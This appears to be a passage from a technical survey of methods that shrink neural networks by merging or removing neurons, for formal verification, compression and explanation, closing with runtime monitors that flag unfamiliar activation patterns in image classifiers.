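The smaller network's maximum is 4, at the input (1, 1), whereas the maximum of N is 2. A verification tool can therefore prove "at most 5" on a network with a single hidden neuron. For "at most 3", the tool returns (1, 1) as a counterexample, but N(1, 1) is only 2, so the counterexample is spurious.

The proof holds only for non-negative values, so the inputs here start at 0. At (1, −1), the original network outputs 2 but the merged network N̄ outputs 0, so N̄ is not an upper bound there. Shifting the inputs to start at 0 and adjusting the neurons' constants to match makes the proof valid again, but can make the bound much looser. For inputs from −1 to 1, the merged toy network can then reach 8, twice the bound that plain intervals give.

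### Refining after a spurious counterexample

Elboher and colleagues handle spurious counterexamples with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Whenever the exact tool finds an input for which the output of N̄ exceeds the limit c but the output of N does not, they split a merged neuron and run the tool again on the resulting larger network.

The loop always ends, provided each run of the tool does, because a finite number of splits restores the original network. One split restores the toy network, so for the query "at most 3", abstraction only added a wasted run on N̄ to the run on N that was needed anyway.

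Which neuron to split matters more in larger networks. Elboher and colleagues score each original neuron against its merged replacement by multiplying the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in the neuron's value on the spurious counterexample. In their example, three neurons have weights 1, 4 and 2 on the input x1, so the merged neuron has weight 4. On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron outputs 4. The scores are 3·3 = 9, 0 and 2·2 = 4, so the method splits off the first neuron and keeps the other two merged.

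Liu and colleagues found that undoing merges in the wrong order can break the upper bound. When two adjacent layers both contain merged neurons, the weights between them depend on which layer was merged first, because the larger of two sums can differ from the sum of the larger terms. Their tool records which steps depend on which others and reverses a step only if no other step depends on it.

### Results on collision-avoidance networks

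Elboher and colleagues ran the loop with Marabou, an exact tool built around the Reluplex algorithm. They tested it on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. The first test checked two properties on each network, for a total of 90 queries, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou solved 58 queries with abstraction and 35 without it. On the queries it solved both ways, abstraction cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes.

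Abstraction performed less well on the robustness queries. Marabou solved 893 of the 900 alone but only 805 with abstraction. On the queries it solved both ways, abstraction cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, but few users would notice that saving. The queries it could solve only without abstraction matter more, and the most likely explanation is that they needed many rounds of refinement.

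In the first test, the abstract networks that settled a query were larger on average than the original, with 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310. They were still much easier to verify, which suggests that neuron count is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the robustness test, the average was 104 neurons.

### Deleting neurons as well as merging them

Merging loses the most precision when two neurons have very different incoming weights, as in the toy network, where the weights on x2 are 1 and −1. Liu and colleagues add a second way to shrink the network. They replace an increasing neuron with a constant upper bound on its value, or a decreasing neuron with a constant lower bound. Folding that constant into the next layer removes the neuron.

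In the toy network, x1 − x2 never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the second neuron with 1 gives

N̄(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1

The maximum is 3, so one run on this network, which has one hidden neuron, proves "at most 3", which merging failed to do. However, the constant is valid only for the inputs used to calculate it, whereas the merged network 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) bounds the toy network for all non-negative inputs.

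Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, first calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. It picks the neuron whose range has the lowest midpoint, on the assumption that this neuron contributes little, and then chooses whichever abstraction step seems to lose less precision. It stops when a sampled input violates the property on the abstract network.

The evaluation compared NARv with the 2020 method on ACAS Xu, using Marabou for both. Each row of the table covers 900 robustness queries with a one-hour limit. "Cautious" merging stops when a sampled input breaks the property, while "full" merging continues as far as possible.

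| Largest change to an input | Solved by NARv | Solved by cautious merging | Solved by full merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |

NARv's advantage grows with the size of the input set. The abstract networks on which it succeeded averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, while those of the 2020 method averaged 684 to 887, more than twice as many as the original network. Liu and colleagues attribute this size to the initial fourfold splitting, but the networks that averaged 104 neurons in the earlier robustness test had been split the same way. Elboher and colleagues found it almost always faster to start with full merging, whereas starting with cautious merging solves more queries in every row here. The two papers used different queries and time limits, so results for this family of methods seem to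 depend heavily on the test.

Liu and colleagues also tested larger networks, with a limit of ten hours per query. On a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons, abstraction raised the number of queries Marabou solved from 16 to 34 out of 48. Planet, another exact tool, solved 21 with abstraction and 1 without. On an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons and a maximum change of 0.05 per pixel, abstraction raised the number Marabou solved from 7 to 20 out of 25. But Planet solved all 25 without abstraction, in 21 minutes on average, so switching from Marabou to Planet would have helped more than abstraction did. Abstraction cut Planet's average time to about 10 minutes.

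### Making refinement less wasteful

After each refinement, the exact tool starts from scratch, even though the new network is almost identical to the old one. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes a way to reuse some of the cases that the tool has already ruled out. Suppose the tool has shown that no violation exists while a merged increasing neuron m is on. After m is split into v and v′, the tool can skip the case where both are on. In that case, m would have been on too and the old network's output would have been at least as high, so any violation would also have been a violation in the old network.

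The rule applies only when the tool has made matching choices about the other neurons, which limits how many cases it removes. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, it reduced the number of unfinished queries from 125 to 102. It made 188 queries faster and 119 slower, and the extra bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time. It also requires modifying the exact tool, which the basic loop can use unchanged.

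*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) changes the limit c instead. If N̄ exceeds N by at least d on every input in the set, it is enough to prove that N̄ never exceeds c + d. The paper's example is a network that computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, with a limit of 800. Its output never exceeds 714. Merging gives 7·ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470, so every input is a spurious counterexample. But the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original, so the limit can rise to 1,486, which the merged network never reaches.

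The program calculates a lower bound L on N̄ and an upper bound U on N, and sets d = L − U if that is positive. A proof then needs N̄ ≤ c + L − U on every input. Since N̄ is never below L, this is possible only if U ≤ c, in which case U already proves the property without an abstract network. In the example, U is 714 and c is 800, so the property is proved before merging starts. Raising the limit from c to c + d therefore cannot prove anything the bounds had not already proved, but when the property is false it can remove spurious counterexamples, which may lead the tool to a real one sooner.

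The results fit this reading. On ACAS Xu and three small MNIST networks, with time limits of two hours and three days respectively, Cohen and colleagues finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the 2020 method. On ACAS Xu, the count rose from 397 to 851. But when they calculated the bounds with plain intervals, they finished 397, the same as without the change. DeepPoly's bounds gave 833, and a symbolic method that needs less computation gave the 851. Much of the gain therefore probably came from good bounds on the original network, which one could check directly before building an abstraction. On one MNIST network, with 15 hidden layers, the new method finished 529 queries, fewer than the old method's 595.

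### Ranges in place of weights

The merged networks so far bound a single output from above. In 2019, Prabhakar and Afzal proposed a two-sided alternative, the interval neural network, in which each weight is a range. To merge several neurons, their method replaces each group of incoming weights with the range from the smallest to the largest. It does the same for the outgoing weights, then multiplies those ranges by the number of neurons merged. The output for an input x is the set of all values that can result from choosing a weight from each range. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) generalises the idea to other kinds of sets and other activation functions.

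The toy network becomes

2·ReLU(x1 + w·x2), with w anywhere from −1 to 1

At (1, 1) this gives the range 0 to 4, which contains the true value of 2. It also gives 0 to 4 at (1, −1), where one-sided merging failed, so the inputs do not have to be non-negative with this construction. However, the upper bound of 4 is no tighter than before.

Soundness requires some choice of weights to reproduce the original output at each input. At (1, 1) the two original neurons output 2 and 0. Choosing w = 0 makes the merged neuron output their average, 1, and doubling it gives the correct sum. In general, such a choice exists if the activation function σ meets two conditions. Its values must never be negative, and for any numbers a1 ≤ … ≤ an there must be some b between a1 and an with

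σ(b) = (σ(a1) + … + σ(an))/n

Every continuous function meets the second condition, and ReLU meets both.

Without these conditions, the merged network can miss the original network's output. For example, suppose two neurons receive x and −x, each feeding its own output, with an activation function that halves negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. At x = 1, the outputs are 1 and −0.5. After merging, a single neuron feeds both outputs through weights between 0 and 2, so the outputs can't have opposite signs, and the original result falls outside the set. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that every activation function with both positive and negative values fails in this way on some network. For a bounded set of inputs, they fix this by adding a constant that makes all the values non-negative, which takes at most one extra neuron per layer. A function that jumps can violate the averaging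 condition, but letting it take any value inside the jump fixes this.

Giving each weight its own range also ignores relations between weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore allow shapes such as octagons, which can record that one weight exceeds another by at most 1. Their paper gives the conditions under which such a network is sound. A sound network may still not be quick to verify, because the verification tool has to handle sets of weights as well as sets of inputs.

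### Merging for one set of inputs

Ladner and Althoff put the ranges in a simpler place, the constants that neurons add to their sums. Their method, part of the CORA toolbox, starts from one given set of inputs and calculates interval bounds for every neuron. It then removes each group of neurons with similar bounds and adds the range of the group's total contribution to the constants in the next layer. The result is sound only for that input set.

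Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. The toy network's second neuron then stays between 0.8 and 1. Removing it leaves ReLU(x1 + x2) plus an unknown number from 0.8 to 1, so the output is bounded between 1.7 and 2.1, while the true range is 1.8 to 2. If both inputs can range from 0 to 1, the same removal gives bounds of 0 and 3. The method therefore loses little precision when the input set is small and many neurons hardly vary on it. Sigmoid neurons are good candidates for removal because their outputs level off near 1, so many of them may stay close to 1 on the whole set.

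Two papers from 2025 build on this construction. The first, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, addresses errors in the verification tools themselves. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the input the tool found, but a report of no violation is harder to check, and bugs in these tools have caused wrong answers. Some tools can therefore write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, but before this paper none could do so for a result that relied on abstraction.

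The proposal is to write the proof in two parts, one showing that the abstract network satisfies the property and the other showing that, if it does, the original does too. For the first part, a version of Marabou that writes proofs can treat each range of constants as a pair of inequalities, or as an extra input with a lower and an upper bound. For the second part, the checker confirms, layer by layer, that the remaining weights match the original ones and that each added range covers the contribution of the removed neurons. The checker doesn't have to find the abstraction, so it can be slow and use exact arithmetic.

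Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a smaller network should have shorter proofs. As of June 2025, this had not been measured, and the scheme had no finished implementation.

### Explaining a classification with a guarantee

The second paper puts the same construction to a different use and has experiments to support it. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, look for the part of an input that is enough to determine its class. A set S of pixels is a sufficient explanation for an image x if

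class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every x′ within ε of x that agrees with x on S

The full set of pixels is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a minimal set, one that is no longer sufficient after removing any pixel. The standard search starts with all pixels fixed and frees them one at a time, leaving a pixel free if a verification tool can prove that the class still cannot change. This takes one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image.

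Bassan and colleagues run each of these queries on an abstract network and refine the network when necessary. In a small example with simplified merging, a network receives the input (0, 1, 1) and gives scores of 15 and 46 to two classes. If the second and third inputs are fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, the abstract network's scores range from 12 to 28 and from 31 to 59. These ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs are a sufficient explanation. If only the third input is fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting one merged neuron in two narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which shows that the third input is sufficient on its own.

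Any explanation proved on the abstract network is valid for the original, though it may contain more pixels than necessary. Refining the network then shrinks the explanation, so the user still has a valid one if time runs out. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the explanations had 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard search on the full network. Abstract networks of a single fixed size gave larger explanations than refinement did, with 507 pixels when keeping 10% of the neurons and 286 when keeping half.

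When run to completion, the method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the time fell from six and a half hours to just under three, which is still far too long for routine use. Anchors, a popular method that relies on random sampling, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The slower method's explanations always meet this strict standard for the chosen ε.

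### One abstraction per property

Each of these networks can be used for only a narrow query. A network that bounds an output from above cannot be used to prove that the output stays above some level. That requires reversing the sign of the output, which turns increasing neurons into decreasing ones, and merging again. A robustness query for another class adds different neurons at the end of the network, so the sorting must also be redone. Deleting neurons, or merging them by their bounds, also ties the abstraction to one set of inputs. Bassan and colleagues build a new abstraction each time they try to release a pixel.

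This adds little work, because building the abstraction takes little time compared with verifying it. Elboher and colleagues found the time spent choosing pairs to merge negligible, and Bassan and colleagues still had a large net gain despite rebuilding for every query. One-sided merging also allows some reuse. For example, the network 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) can be used to prove that the toy network stays below 5 on the whole square, and later that it stays below 1 when both inputs are at most 0.2. Abstract Neural Networks allow the most reuse, since they bound every output from above and below for all inputs, but the resulting ranges are wide.

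A smaller network that bounds the original is suitable only for proofs. Its merging rule pushes every error in the same direction, which makes the proof valid but also makes the network a poor predictor of the original's output. In the toy example, the merged network outputs 4 at (1, 1), where the original outputs 2.

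## Building a smaller network that behaves like the original

A smaller network can also be built to resemble the original on ordinary inputs, instead of bounding its output from above. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) argue in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* that abstraction deserves study apart from any one use. An abstract network might speed up verification, run on cheaper hardware, or show where a trained network is redundant. For all of these uses, they want it to mimic the whole classification process, not just one property as in the method of Elboher and colleagues.

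Mohr (2025), in *Safer AI via Exploiting the Structure of Learned Systems*, states the task precisely. Given a network N, a set X of inputs and an error margin ε, find a smaller network Ñ such that

|N(x) − Ñ(x)| < ε for every x in X

A smaller network can almost never match the original exactly. Mohr reports that removing even one neuron that contributed to the output changed the function. In practice, one therefore looks for neurons that are similar enough to merge, judging similarity by either their weights or their activations.

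### Neurons with similar weights

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts bisimulation, a notion of equivalence between systems, to neural networks. Two neurons in the same layer are equivalent if they have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total incoming weight from each group of equivalent neurons in the previous layer.

Two neurons can be equivalent even if their individual incoming weights differ, because only the total weight from each group of equivalent neurons has to match. In Prabhakar's example, two neurons always have the same value h. One later neuron weights them by 1 and 3, and another weights them by 2 and 2. Both later neurons receive 4h, so they are equivalent too. Merging each pair into a single neuron leaves two neurons joined by a weight of 4, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

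Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network of this kind. It starts with all neurons of a layer in one group and splits the group wherever its members differ. But trained weights rarely match exactly, so this usually removes few neurons. A looser version, δ-bisimulation, lets the constants and totals differ by up to δ, but then there is no single best grouping. With δ = 0.2, for instance, a neuron with an incoming weight of 1.0 can be grouped with one whose weight is 0.8 or one whose weight is 1.2, but not with both.

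### Neurons with similar activations

In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok and colleagues compare neurons by their outputs. They run the network on sample inputs and record each neuron's outputs as a list. Neurons with similar lists behave nearly the same way on those inputs, even if their weights differ.

The toy network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows the difference. On the inputs (0.2, 0), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.8, 0), the first neuron outputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. These outputs are close even though the neurons' weights on x2 are 1 and −1. Keeping only the first neuron and adding up the outgoing weights gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), the same network that one-sided merging produced. On the sample, it outputs 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6, while the original outputs 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. But at (1, −1) it still outputs 0 instead of 2, because the sample contained no similar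 input.

For a real network, DeepAbstract groups the lists with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each cluster and gives that neuron the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights. It works from the first hidden layer to the last, searching for the smallest number of clusters that keeps accuracy above a chosen level.

On MNIST, this removed 5.7% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 50 neurons, 30.2% with layers of 200, and 61.7% with layers of 1,000, while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Adding layers made little difference. In another test, which let accuracy fall to about 95%, the last three of six layers shrank to around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500, so much of the width of these networks was apparently unnecessary.

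Ashok and colleagues also transferred proofs from the smaller network to the original. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. They then removed 14.7% of the neurons, ran DeepPoly on the smaller network, and widened its bounds to allow for the merging. This proved the original network robust for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 19.4% removed, DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust for 196 images, but none of the proofs transferred to the original because the widened bounds were too loose.

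The argument for these transferred proofs has a gap, because the widening uses the distance between each neuron and its representative measured on the sample, whereas a robustness query also covers inputs near the sample. For example, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) both output 0 at x = −1, so the recorded distance is 0, but at x = 0.5 they output 0.5 and 1. A valid transfer needs a bound on the distance over the whole neighbourhood, like the interval bounds that Bassan and colleagues use in their sound merging.

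### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Clustering misses some redundancy. Mohr gives the example of three neurons with the recorded lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). No two are close, so clustering would keep all three. But the third list is the second plus twice the first, so the third neuron is unnecessary. LiNNA, a tool by Chau and colleagues, looks for such combinations, so each neuron it keeps can help replace many others.

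The first step is to choose which neurons to keep. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-complete, so LiNNA offers two heuristics. The greedy one tries removing each remaining neuron in every layer, removes the one that causes the smallest error, and repeats. The faster one keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over the sample, assuming they carry the most information.

Next, LiNNA finds the coefficients. Suppose a hidden layer has three neurons, h1 to h3, that feed two outputs, and h1 is to go. The sample contains three inputs:

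| Neuron | Outputs on the sample | Outgoing weights before | Outgoing weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (removed) | 1.1, 1.1, 1.9 | [1, 2] | – |
| h2 (kept) | 2, 0, 2 | [−1, 3] | [−0.5, 4] |
| h3 (kept) | 0, 4, 4 | [−2, 1] | [−1.75, 1.5] |

Write z for the recorded list of h1, and A for the matrix whose columns are the lists of h2 and h3. Orthogonal projection gives the combination with the smallest total squared error:

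α = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

Here α is (0.5, 0.25). The combination 0.5·h2 + 0.25·h3 outputs 1, 1 and 2, which differs from h1 by 0.1 on each input. Neither h2 nor h3 could have replaced h1 on its own, since even the closer one, h2, is off by 1.1 on the second input.

Finally, LiNNA passes the outgoing weights of h1 to the kept neurons in these proportions:

h2: [−1, 3] + 0.5·[1, 2] = [−0.5, 4]

h3: [−2, 1] + 0.25·[1, 2] = [−1.75, 1.5]

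On the first input, the two output sums fall from −0.9 to −1 and from 8.2 to 8. These errors of 0.1 and 0.2 are the 0.1 error in h1 multiplied by its old outgoing weights, 1 and 2.

The combination has no constant term, so when it uses only varying neurons, it may poorly reproduce a neuron that always outputs 3. The faster shortcut removes such a neuron first because it has no variance. The pruning method in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) also removes low-variance neurons, but it adds their average contribution to the constants of the next layer, which would preserve this neuron's contribution exactly.

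### Putting neurons back

LiNNA records every change, so it can undo any replacement, not just the latest. To restore h1, it subtracts 0.5·[1, 2] and 0.25·[1, 2] from the kept neurons' weights and reconnects h1 with its old outgoing weights. If the previous layer has also lost neurons, LiNNA adjusts h1's incoming weights to match.

Chau and colleagues restore neurons when the abstract network puts an input in a different class from the original. They tried three ways of choosing the neuron:

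- restore the one whose combination is furthest from its true value on that input;
- also take into account how strongly a change would affect the output, using the gradients that serve in training;
- try restoring each removed neuron in turn and pick the one that helps most.

They tested these rules on networks that had lost half their neurons. Trying every neuron fixed a typical misclassified image after restoring one or two neurons, but took about four seconds. The simple distance rule took less than a second and restored more neurons, and the resulting networks were more accurate on test data. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, removing too many neurons and then restoring some by the distance rule gave better accuracy than removing only enough to reach the target size. They attribute this to refinement, which can adapt to the inputs at hand, whereas the first abstraction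 uses only training data.

### How far networks shrink

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, LiNNA removed about 60% of the neurons from networks with three layers of 100 neurons before accuracy fell noticeably. On FashionMNIST, bisimulation's accuracy was already falling rapidly with 40% of the neurons removed. For CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy did not stay level at first as neurons were removed. Chau and colleagues suggest that this has to do with the networks' size and accuracy, since good feedforward networks for CIFAR-10 are harder to train.

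Wider networks can lose a larger share of their neurons. On MNIST networks with 400 or more neurons per layer, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for bisimulation. Mohr's overall figures are 60% for LiNNA, 40% for DeepAbstract and 30% for bisimulation. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which depend on how much loss counts as significant. For example, with its own limit of a one-percentage-point loss in accuracy, DeepAbstract removed only 15.5% of the neurons from a network with three layers of 100.

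The variance shortcut was nearly as accurate as the greedy search and much faster. These are the median times in seconds to shrink two MNIST networks, over a range of reduction rates:

| Method | 3 layers of 100 | 7 layers of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiNNA, variance | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| LiNNA, greedy | 56 | 230 |
| DeepAbstract | 187 | 2,419 |
| Bisimulation | 1.1 | 1.8 |

On wider networks, LiNNA with the variance shortcut became faster than bisimulation. With four layers of 500 neurons, it took about 3 seconds on average, while bisimulation took 8.5. Finding the coefficients by linear programming, which minimises absolute instead of squared errors, did not improve accuracy. With the greedy search, it took over an hour and a half on the smaller network in the table.

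Chau and colleagues conclude that activations are a better guide than weights. When they ran LiNNA on weights alone, it did worse than bisimulation at low reduction rates and better at high ones. Both methods that use activations were generally more accurate than either bisimulation or the weights-only version of LiNNA.

Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, qualify this conclusion by separating how to choose which neurons to merge from how to build the merged neuron. They trained ten networks on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid neurons. At strong compression, the best results came from grouping neurons by weights and then fitting each merged neuron to recorded activations. Even activations from random inputs helped with fitting, but grouping neurons by those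 activations worked badly. Their grouping also uses outgoing weights, which bisimulation ignores, and this may explain part of the difference. They did not test ReLU networks, for which the fitting step would need a different method.

### How the error bound grows with depth

LiNNA comes with a bound on the difference between the two networks:

‖Ñ(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ b·(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a)

with a = λ·(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ·‖W‖·ε

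L is the number of layers, including input and output. The other terms are:

- λ, the most by which the activation function can magnify a difference, which is 1 for ReLU;
- ‖W‖, the largest norm of any weight matrix, which limits how much one layer's weights can magnify a difference;
- ε, the largest gap between a removed neuron and the combination that replaces it;
- η, the extra magnification from the weights added to kept neurons.

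The formula comes from tracking the error layer by layer, starting from zero at the input. Each later layer multiplies the error so far by at most a and adds at most b, so the total is at most b·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(L−2)).

Suppose λ = 1, ‖W‖ = 2, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, so that a = 2.5 and b = 0.02. With L = 4, the bound grows from 0.02 to 0.07 to about 0.2. If the original gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2, an error of 0.2 in each cannot change the class. With L = 11, the bound is about 127, which is too large to rule out a change of class.

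The theorem also needs a correction. As printed, η sums the signed coefficients, so 10 and −10 cancel. But if one kept neuron's value is slightly too high and the other's is slightly too low, these coefficients magnify both errors and the results add up. A valid bound must sum the absolute values, which increases *a* and loosens the bound.

The formula also holds only for inputs on which ε holds. For a finite sample, one could run both networks and measure the exact difference, so the formula becomes useful when someone can prove a value of ε for a whole region of inputs.

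Prabhakar's bound for δ-bisimulation holds for any input but grows even faster. Its growth factor per layer is 2λ times the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. For a ReLU network with layers of 100 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1, that factor is 20. The bound also requires a limit on how much the whole network can magnify a difference, which is hard to calculate well.

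Measured errors are much smaller than these bounds. Chau and colleagues compared each neuron's error on test images with its largest error on the training data. After they reduced an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons by 30%, the typical test error was a small fraction of that maximum, though a few images exceeded it. As they removed more neurons, typical errors stayed low but the largest errors rose steadily. Mohr describes the gap between the bound and the measured errors as an open problem.

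### Pruning and distillation

Machine-learning engineers commonly shrink networks by distillation or pruning. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to copy the outputs of the large one, so the new neurons don't correspond to anything in the original. Pruning deletes neurons or connections that seem unimportant. Engineers usually then train the pruned network further (fine-tuning) to recover accuracy, which changes the remaining weights and therefore what each neuron does. LiNNA, by contrast, keeps a formula that expresses each removed neuron in terms of the kept ones. Chau and colleagues consider this link essential for transferring a proof or a counterexample to the original.

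The difference also shows up in behaviour. Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, halved the amount of computation in VGG16, a convolutional network with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Several methods kept accuracy between 93.2% and 93.6%. They then measured fidelity, the share of test images on which the smaller network agreed with the original:

| Network | Agreement with the original |
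|---|---|
| Pruned by weight size, then fine-tuned | 93.2% |
| Pruned at random, then fine-tuned | 93.2% |
| Full-size network trained separately | 93.0% |
| Method of Chee and colleagues | 97.3% |

Pruning and fine-tuning had in effect produced a different classifier of about the same quality. LiNNA's main experiments report accuracy, which cannot show such a difference. If the original network is 98% accurate and the abstract one 97%, they could still disagree on up to 5% of inputs. Fidelity would be the better measure because the method's stated aim is to mimic the original, but high fidelity on test data is not enough to justify replacing one network with the other.

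The method of Chee and colleagues is a form of pruning. Two years before LiNNA, it expressed removed neurons as linear combinations of kept ones and passed the correction to the next layer. For a network with one hidden layer, Chee and colleagues bound the average error on new inputs from the same source, with high probability. This guarantee is weaker than a bound for every input, but it is a formal relation between the two networks, which Chau and colleagues say compression methods lack. Retraining breaks this relation, but some pruning methods do not retrain. Mohr lists a comparison with compression methods as future work.

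### The same algebra on larger networks

Most tests on larger networks also come from research on compression. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, apply a correction after any method has deleted or merged neurons. They record activations on a small sample and calculate

B = HᵀK·(KᵀK + cI)⁻¹

where H holds the recorded values of all the original neurons, K those of the reduced set, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the next layer's weights by B completes the correction. With c = 0, this is LiNNA's projection. A small positive c keeps the coefficients stable when some kept neurons are nearly redundant.

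Tang and colleagues tested this on hundreds of trained image networks, including 576 versions of ResNet-18 and 72 of CLIP, and on language models such as LLaMA-2-7B. The correction consistently improved the compressed networks without retraining, and 128 images were enough to calculate it for the image models. On ResNet-18, it narrowed the gap to fine-tuned networks but did not close it. For language models, they recorded the activations again after compressing each layer, so that later corrections could compensate for earlier errors.

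Other work applies related methods to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. *STAT* (2024) extends the approach of Chee and colleagues to attention heads, the parts that combine information from different positions in a text. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) deletes neurons from large language models and refits the remaining weights by least squares. These studies show that the algebra works on networks far larger than those used for MNIST, but a good fit on a sample does not bound the error on inputs outside it.

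Merging neurons by their activations has also been used outside verification and compression, as Chau and colleagues hoped. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons whose outputs rise and fall together on a sample of inputs and whose on/off states rarely differ, to make it easier to find the input that gives a network's best output.

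## Watching a deployed network for unfamiliar activations

Engineers verify or shrink a network before they deploy it, and monitor it afterwards. A monitor runs beside the network and accepts or rejects each prediction, using an abstract model of how the network behaved on its training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) present such checks as an addition to design-time verification and testing, not a replacement.

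Monitors are useful partly because verification is limited. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) point out in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* that verification tools need an expert to specify the dangerous behaviour in advance, and that the tools they knew could handle only networks with few neurons. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem add in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* that nobody writes a specification for a network that learns from examples, and that engineers often discover abnormal behaviour only once the system is running.

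DeepZ, also from 2018, could handle tens of thousands of neurons, at least in networks trained to be easy to verify, so the complaint about size is weaker than it sounds. The missing specification is a more lasting problem, because robustness queries can't establish what happens when a network receives a picture of a scooter but has no class for it.

The network must always choose one of its known classes, so it will give the scooter a wrong label, perhaps "car", and its confidence may still be high. Confidence is usually measured by the softmax score, which rescales the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of clothing from FashionMNIST and plotted these scores for images of those classes and of a fourth, unknown one. For the known images, the network usually gave one or two of the three classes a score of practically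 zero, and it tended to do the same for the unknown images. Only a confidence threshold as high as 0.9 or 0.99 would reject the unknown images. This is not surprising, since nothing in ordinary training lowers a network's confidence on new kinds of input. Some monitors therefore watch the hidden layers instead.

### Storing which neurons are on

Cheng and colleagues watch one ReLU layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of an image. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each class c, they store the set Z_c(0) of activation patterns from all images of that class that the network classifies correctly.

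A monitor that accepted only these exact patterns would reject far too much, so they enlarge the set in steps:

Z_c(γ) = Z_c(γ − 1) plus every pattern that differs from one of its members in exactly one neuron

The set Z_c(γ) contains every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a recorded one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ neurons. When the deployed network predicts class c, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in Z_c(γ) and raises a warning if it is not.

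Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only recorded pattern is 001. With γ = 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2, it accepts everything except 110 and is nearly useless. Real layers have more neurons, but the trade-off is the same. Using a separate set of labelled images, Cheng and colleagues raise γ until a warning is reasonably likely to mean a wrong prediction.

The enlarged sets can be too large to store as lists, so the program keeps each one in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one neuron after another and lets patterns share common parts. Looking up a pattern takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. To enlarge a set, the program lets one neuron take any value, so that 001 becomes "any value, then 01", repeats this for every neuron, and combines the results.

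The diagrams become unmanageable beyond about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class, as measured by the gradient. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class's output. The other neurons may take any state.

They tested the monitor on an MNIST network, watching all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer, and on a traffic-sign network, where they monitored only the "stop" class and a quarter of the 84 neurons:

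| Network | γ | Images with a warning | Share of those that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
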